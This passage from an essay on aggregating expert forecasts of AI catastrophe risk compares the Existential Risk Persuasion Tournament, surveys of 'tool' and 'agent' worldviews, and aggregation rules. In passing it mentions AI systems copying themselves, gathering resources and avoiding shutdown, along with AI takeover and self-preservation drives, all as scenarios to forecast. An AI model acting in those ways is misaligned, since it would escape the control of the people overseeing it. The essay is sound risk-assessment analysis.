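| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Where to put more or fewer resources | Mean score | AI-enabled human takeover | Probably not, but the scores don't rank probabilities |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI and engineered pathogens by 2100 | Median of each group | AI in both groups | Yes for extinction, if the geometric mean of odds includes the zeros |
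| Forecasting Research Institute | Mass death from AI by 2100 and democratic backsliding by 2040 | Median | Neither, because the events aren't comparable | No |

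## Whether any rule is defensible when forecasters hold different worldviews

A committee that wants to combine estimates of AI risk needs to know why its experts disagree. If they share a worldview and differ only because they saw different evidence or made different mistakes, averaging will cancel much of the difference. If they hold different worldviews, the average may reflect one that none of them holds.

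### Telling a worldview from noise

Noise should shrink when people share their evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the basis for this expectation, Robert Aumann's theorem. Perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who all know one another's current probabilities, must have the same probabilities. If people still disagree after a long and honest exchange, that suggests they started from different assumptions or don't reason as the theorem requires.

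A worldview should also affect a forecaster's answers to many questions. Random errors, such as misplaced decimal points, are unrelated from one estimate to the next, so noise alone would produce no correlation between the estimates for misalignment and concentration. On the five-forecaster panel, the log-odds for the two risks have a correlation of −0.93, meaning that forecasters who gave one risk a higher probability tended to give the other a lower one. A positive correlation would be weaker evidence of a worldview, because some people give high numbers for everything.

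### What happened when forecasters argued

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hoped that argument would produce agreement. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, which rewarded 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for both accuracy and persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups should have converged on good predictions but didn't. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports minimal convergence after months of debate and millions of words, with the widest disagreement about AI.

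One possible explanation is that the participants never properly understood one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this with the two camps mentioned in the section on track records. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people spent eight weeks considering whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Pairs from opposite camps met by video every two weeks, and each person had to summarise the other's view.

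| Camp | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the other camp. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Argument may not explain all of this narrowing. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

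The participants and researchers also proposed about 250 near-term questions whose answers might bring the camps together. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The answer was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that nobody should expect one question to narrow such a wide disagreement much, because if such a question existed, people would probably disagree less already.

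Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned camp gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that at least one very bad outcome would occur within the next thousand years. The list of outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. In a ranking that only counts catastrophes before 2100, the disagreement about timing appears as a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

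Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned camp started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter under the institute's summary doubted that this amounts to a general worldview, because the concerned participants might trust long arguments about AI and distrust them elsewhere. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about subjects other than AI. Another commenter suggested that sceptics can point to precedent, while anyone who expects a break with precedent has to argue for it.

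Forecasters may also keep disagreeing out of stubbornness, which is common in science. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent on a joint study described a change of belief, while 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines how experts' beliefs about AI are connected. The survey went to 1,090 people, and 111 AI experts responded, rating their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry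 about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

The pattern fits a difference in worldview, but only loosely. Field's diagram links two beliefs whenever their correlation reaches 0.25, and at that level one answer explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Many of the experts presumably held some beliefs from each worldview.

Participants also read one of four short passages, ranging from a leading researcher's case for worrying about AI to an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, whichever passage they read. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this stage.

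Field offers a rival explanation, that the sceptics don't know the arguments. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But the sceptics in the two-camp study read the arguments, could summarise them well and still ended at 0.12%, which weakens this explanation. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

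These studies suggest that the gap between the camps comes mostly from worldviews. Estimates also vary within the camps, and much of that variation could be noise. The sceptics' final estimates, for example, ranged from one in a million to one in fifty. There are at least five ways to respond to such a disagreement.

The worked examples below split the five forecasters into two camps. Forecasters 1, 2 and 3, who mainly fear what people will do with AI, are the tool camp, and forecasters 4 and 5 are the agent camp.

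| Camp | Average for misalignment | Average for misuse | Average for concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool camp | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |
| Agent camp | 40% | 6% | 0.15% |

### Treat the worldviews as rival models

The case for a weighted arithmetic mean has three premises:

1. Exactly one of the worldviews is right.
2. If a worldview is right, the chance of each catastrophe is the figure its holders give.
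3. Someone can say how probable it is that each worldview is right.

The weighted mean then follows from the law of total probability, with the probabilities from the third premise as weights. On the panel, misalignment ranks above concentration when the agent camp's weight exceeds 18.6%, so the whole dispute is now about that weight.

Weighting each forecaster equally gives the agent camp 40% of the weight, but the number of people who hold a worldview is poor evidence that it is right. If a survey recruited six more people with the tool camp's average views, the agent camp's weight would fall to 18.2%. Concentration would then rank first, even though nobody had offered a new model or new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds, so the views of a camp's members are hardly independent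 evidence.

Giving each worldview the same weight avoids this problem and puts misalignment first at 20.4%, with misuse at 5.5% and concentration at 5.1%. But someone could then double a worldview's influence by describing it as two separate worldviews.

Track records don't show how much weight each camp should get either, since the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on near-term questions. Weighting the two camps' final medians of 20% and 0.12% equally gives about 10%. To get an average below 1%, someone would have to be more than 95% sure that the sceptics' worldview is right.

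Each camp would be that sure of its own worldview, or nearly. If the tool camp gives its worldview a weight of 95%, concentration comes out at 9.5% and misalignment at 2.8%. If the agent camp does the same, misalignment comes out at 38%. So each camp gets its own ranking back. The formula usefully reduces a disagreement about three risks to one about a single number, but somebody outside both camps has to supply that number.

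The first premise is the weakest, because both worldviews may be wrong. Suppose a committee reserves some weight for worldviews that nobody on the panel holds. In the worst case for misalignment, the missing worldview makes concentration certain and misalignment impossible. Even then, with equal weights for the five forecasters, misalignment ranks first if the reserved share is below 9.5%. A committee that thinks there is a one-in-five chance that everyone on the panel is badly wrong can't be sure of any ranking.

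The second premise fails if forecasters have already allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 80% if AI systems become agents and zero if they remain tools. One is 75% sure of the agent view and answers 60%, and the other is 25% sure of it and answers 20%. Neither answer is the risk under a single worldview, but their mean, 40%, is the risk if the two worldviews are equally likely. When forecasters agree on the risk under each worldview, taking the arithmetic mean of their answers is the same as averaging the probabilities they give each worldview, so this failure does little harm.

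### Meet halfway in log-odds

Some groups need one figure that both camps can accept. The geometric mean of odds requires equal concessions from two equally weighted camps if those are measured in log-odds, but not if they are measured in percentage points. Fairness alone doesn't determine which scale to use. For estimates of 0.12% and 20%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The sceptics multiply their odds by about 14 and the concerned camp divides its odds by about 14, but the sceptics move by 1.6 percentage points and the concerned camp by 18.3.

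A forecaster can reach an estimate as low as 0.1% by assuming that the world changes slowly, and that assumption gives the other forecasters no new evidence. So the best argument for this rule on ordinary questions, that a calibrated forecaster needs strong evidence to reach a very low estimate, doesn't apply when forecasters hold different worldviews. After eight weeks of discussion, the two camps had heard most of each other's evidence, so there was little left for the rule to combine.

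Its other attraction, external Bayesianity, requires people to agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. But the camps looked to different evidence. The concerned camp's most informative questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

As a rule of thumb, some defenders of the geometric mean of odds use it for experts' considered views and use the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another. For example, one model might assume that transformative AI will grow out of today's methods, and another that it will come from computer emulations of brains. On the panel, misuse ranks first if the estimates are considered views, and misalignment ranks first if they are the outputs of mutually exclusive models.

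A critic replied that a person's judgement is itself a kind of model, which blurs the line between the two cases. The response was that the important thing is how much people's information differs. Members of the same camp probably have different information, while the two camps hold assumptions that can't both be true. A committee could therefore use the geometric mean of odds within each camp and the arithmetic mean between them.

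| Step | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, tool camp | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds, agent camp | 38.0% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic mean, camps weighted equally | 19.2% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Arithmetic mean, camps weighted by size | 15.5% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

Misalignment ranks first with either set of weights, and only second place changes. This two-step method fits the evidence about worldviews and noise better than either mean alone, but the arguments about weights still apply fully to its second step.

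Fairness is a doubtful reason for choosing a probability, because a probability is a claim about the world and a compromise between forecasters doesn't make that claim more accurate. If a committee intends its number as a compromise rather than a forecast, it should label it that way, because a reader who multiplies 1.7% by the number of lives at stake will be using it as a forecast.

### Keep the whole set of probabilities

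Imprecise probability is the view that a person can rationally hold a set of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. Its supporters argue that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence behind them. On this view, if no evidence determines how to weight the worldviews, it is sensible to keep every worldview's probabilities and assert only what is true under all of them.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a six-sided die to explain a related idea, giving a lower and an upper probability. If someone knows that one side has a star and that three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure Belief and the upper figure Plausibility. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness.

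All five forecasters on the panel rank misuse second, but the equally weighted mean ranks it last. Someone who can't rule out either worldview probably can't rule out a mixture of the two, and so can't be sure that misuse ranks second. The only claim about the ranking that holds for every mixture is that misuse is never first.

Which risks can rank first under a weighted arithmetic mean depends on the forecasters' estimates. Each forecaster puts misuse below the average of their own estimates for the other two risks. For example, forecaster 1 gives misuse 5% and the other two an average of 5.05%, while forecaster 4 gives misuse 7% and the other two an average of 10.1%. Any weighted arithmetic mean preserves this relation, so misuse always ranks below at least one of the other risks.

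A set of probabilities alone gives little help to a committee that has to act, because the decision depends on the rule for using the set. Suppose the committee has enough money to halve one of the three risks, and all three catastrophes are equally bad. One well-known rule allows any choice that is best under at least one of the probabilities in the set. Under this rule, the committee could halve misalignment or concentration but not misuse. Another well-known rule is to make the choice with the best worst case. Under that rule, the committee would halve misuse, because doing so removes at least 2 percentage points of risk on every forecaster's figures, while halving either of the others might remove only 0.05.

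Critics also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet wins $25 if a misalignment catastrophe doesn't happen and loses $20 if it does, and a second bet has the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If someone's probability of catastrophe ranges from 0.1% to 60%, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other, so they might refuse both when offered one at a time.

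Defenders reply that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming will take both, and that nothing in the theory requires a refusal. They answer the complaint that the ranking is thin by saying that a sharper one would need weights nobody can justify. This is a fair account of what the panel knows, but it doesn't help the committee choose between misalignment and concentration.

### Divide the money instead of ranking the risks

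A committee may not need a ranking if it can give each worldview a share of the budget. Open Philanthropy has called a version of this worldview diversification. Supporters argue that nobody can put the worldviews on a common scale, that several of them deserve some support, and that the first dollars spent on a problem usually do more good than later ones.

Suppose a fund has $100 million. Spending all of it on one risk would remove a tenth of that risk, and spending a quarter of it would remove a twentieth. Under one plan, the fund divides the money to remove the most risk according to the panel's arithmetic means. Under the other, the tool camp controls $60 million and the agent camp $40 million, and each spends its share in the proportions that would be best according to its own average figures. The last two columns give the total risk removed, in percentage points, as each camp would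 calculate it.

| Plan | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Removed on the tool camp's figures | Removed on the agent camp's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget | $80.6m | $8.6m | $10.8m | 0.55 | 3.77 |
| Separate budgets | $39.5m | $12.8m | $47.7m | 0.92 | 2.74 |

With all the money, the tool camp could remove 1.12 points by its own estimates, and the agent camp could remove 4.04 by its own. The single budget achieves 49% of that best result for the tool camp and 93% for the agent camp, while separate budgets achieve 82% and 68%. By the panel's mean estimate, separate budgets remove 1.65 points instead of 1.84, so protecting both camps reduces the expected benefit by about a tenth.

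Budget shares are in one sense weights, but small changes in them matter less. Raising the agent camp's weight from 18% to 19% changes the top-ranked risk under the arithmetic mean from concentration to misalignment, while the same change in its budget share moves only $1 million. Counting worldviews remains a problem, since a camp that splits into two "worldviews" might ask for two shares.

Separate budgets can also work against each other. As in the earlier argument about coups, money that prevents a human takeover might leave the world more exposed to an AI takeover, and the agent camp would then have to spend part of its share undoing the tool camp's work. The camps could instead bargain, and might prefer to pay jointly for something that serves both, such as the audits for hidden loyalties from that argument. But to bargain they would have to compare what each gives up, which dividing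 the money was supposed to avoid.

### Leave the probabilities out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject the use of these probabilities by governments, though not by academics or companies. They start from the principle that a government must justify any policy that restricts people's freedom, and can't do so with controversial beliefs that reasonable people reject. They then go through the three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

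Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction by AI by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, because nothing that has happened resembles it closely enough. They also have no theory of technological progress and how societies govern it that is comparable to the one scientists use to estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from the observed frequency of small ones. Forecasters could ask for trust because of their track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show skill at estimating very rare events.

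They support this last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, we would need about a hundred million questions to be confident that the first forecaster would come out ahead under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. So many questions are needed partly because the two forecasters give different answers to only one in a hundred. A test of only rare events would need far fewer, as the earlier example with 445 questions shows, but skill on those events would still have to carry over to AI.

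Narayanan and Kapoor argue that combining forecasts doesn't make them trustworthy, because most forecasters may share the same biases. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose. But the two groups have similar track records, which weakens the case for that preference and supports the general doubt about whom to trust.

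They conclude that governments should adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development because they think these restrictions would probably increase the risk.

Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that this advice contains forecasts too. Calling a risk negligible is an estimate, claiming that restrictions would increase the risk raises the question of how much, and a policy that suits a range of estimates needs a stated range. Aryeh Englander, a reader, made a similar point in the discussion on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay. If the probabilities are too uncertain to support restrictions, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions are harmful, and a policy should do some good whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that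 the burden of proof isn't symmetrical, because people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify doing so. That may be the right standard for a government, but it is a principle about the use of power, and someone who sets the burden of proof differently could accept all their evidence and reject their conclusion.

Hickman also defends putting numbers on unique events, citing Metaculus forecasts of whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Forecasters put the chance at 34% on 15 December 2021 and 45% on 28 January 2022, then raised it to 70% overnight on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is better evidence for forecasting wars, which have many precedents, than for forecasting AI risk.

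Another of Hickman's examples unintentionally makes a better case for stating estimates as numbers. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a certain major cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the original figure. Words such as "tiny" and "more concerned" would have hidden the mistake.

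For the five-forecaster panel, this position gives no ranking and recommends measures that every forecaster would find worthwhile. Suppose audits for hidden loyalties would remove a tenth of the misalignment risk and a tenth of the concentration risk. By every forecaster's figures, that would be at least 1 percentage point of risk. A measure that removed a fifth of the misalignment risk alone would remove 12 points by forecaster 5's figures and 0.02 by forecaster 1's. A government could justify the audits to the whole panel, but it would need the panel's probabilities to know that.

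### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Unanimous support for a policy is less reassuring if people support it for reasons that can't all be right. The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler illustrated it with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. An observer who respects both men's wishes still knows that at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances.

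Two camps could agree on AI policy in the same way. Suppose a government proposes to merge all AI companies into one national project. If AI systems stay controllable, the project will give that government dominance over its rivals. If they don't, the project will fail in public and every country will halt AI development. The first camp wants dominance and dreads a halt, while the second has the opposite preferences.

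| Camp | Chance that AI stays controllable | Value of the project if it does | Value of the project if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | +10 | −20 | +7 |
| Second | 10% | −20 | +10 | +7 |

Both camps support the project equally, although one will gain 10 and the other will lose 20 whatever happens. If they agreed that the chance was 50%, each would expect a loss of 5 and oppose the project. No shared probability would keep both in favour, because the first camp needs it to be above two-thirds and the second needs it to be below one-third.

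Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler concluded that a group should be required to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where the members also agree about the probabilities. They proved that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, a group that follows this weaker principle must use a weighted arithmetic mean of its members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their values. Like the other arguments for the arithmetic mean, this one does not determine the weights.

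A combined ranking can reasonably put first a risk that no forecaster put first. Suppose one forecaster gives misalignment, misuse and concentration 1%, 9% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 9% and 1%. Both think another risk is more probable than misuse, but they disagree about which one. If either might be right, averaging their estimates gives 5.5%, 9% and 5.5%, so misuse should rank first.

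So ranking misuse first when no forecaster on the panel does isn't enough to condemn the geometric mean of odds. A stronger objection is that the rule can make a group choose a bet that every member likes less. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a misuse catastrophe happens, and another pays $50 for each of the other two catastrophes that happens. Every forecaster would prefer the second ticket, since each puts misuse below the average of the other two risks. But the geometric means of odds make the first ticket worth $5.30 and the second about $2.50, so a group that used them would choose the first. The forecasters prefer the second ticket for incompatible reasons, but they all want the money. No weighted arithmetic mean would favor the first ticket.

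Experts can agree that researchers should worry about catastrophic AI risks and still hold different worldviews, so their agreement is poor evidence about which risk comes first. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But when Field asked for the biggest misconception about such risks, one expert answered that the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, and another pointed to slow damage to society from fake news and inequality.

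A committee can check for spurious unanimity by asking whether each camp would still support the policy if it adopted the other camp's probabilities. The national project fails this test because both camps would turn against it. The audits pass because a member of the tool camp would value them more with forecaster 5's beliefs, and forecaster 5 would still expect them to remove about a percentage point of risk with forecaster 1's beliefs.
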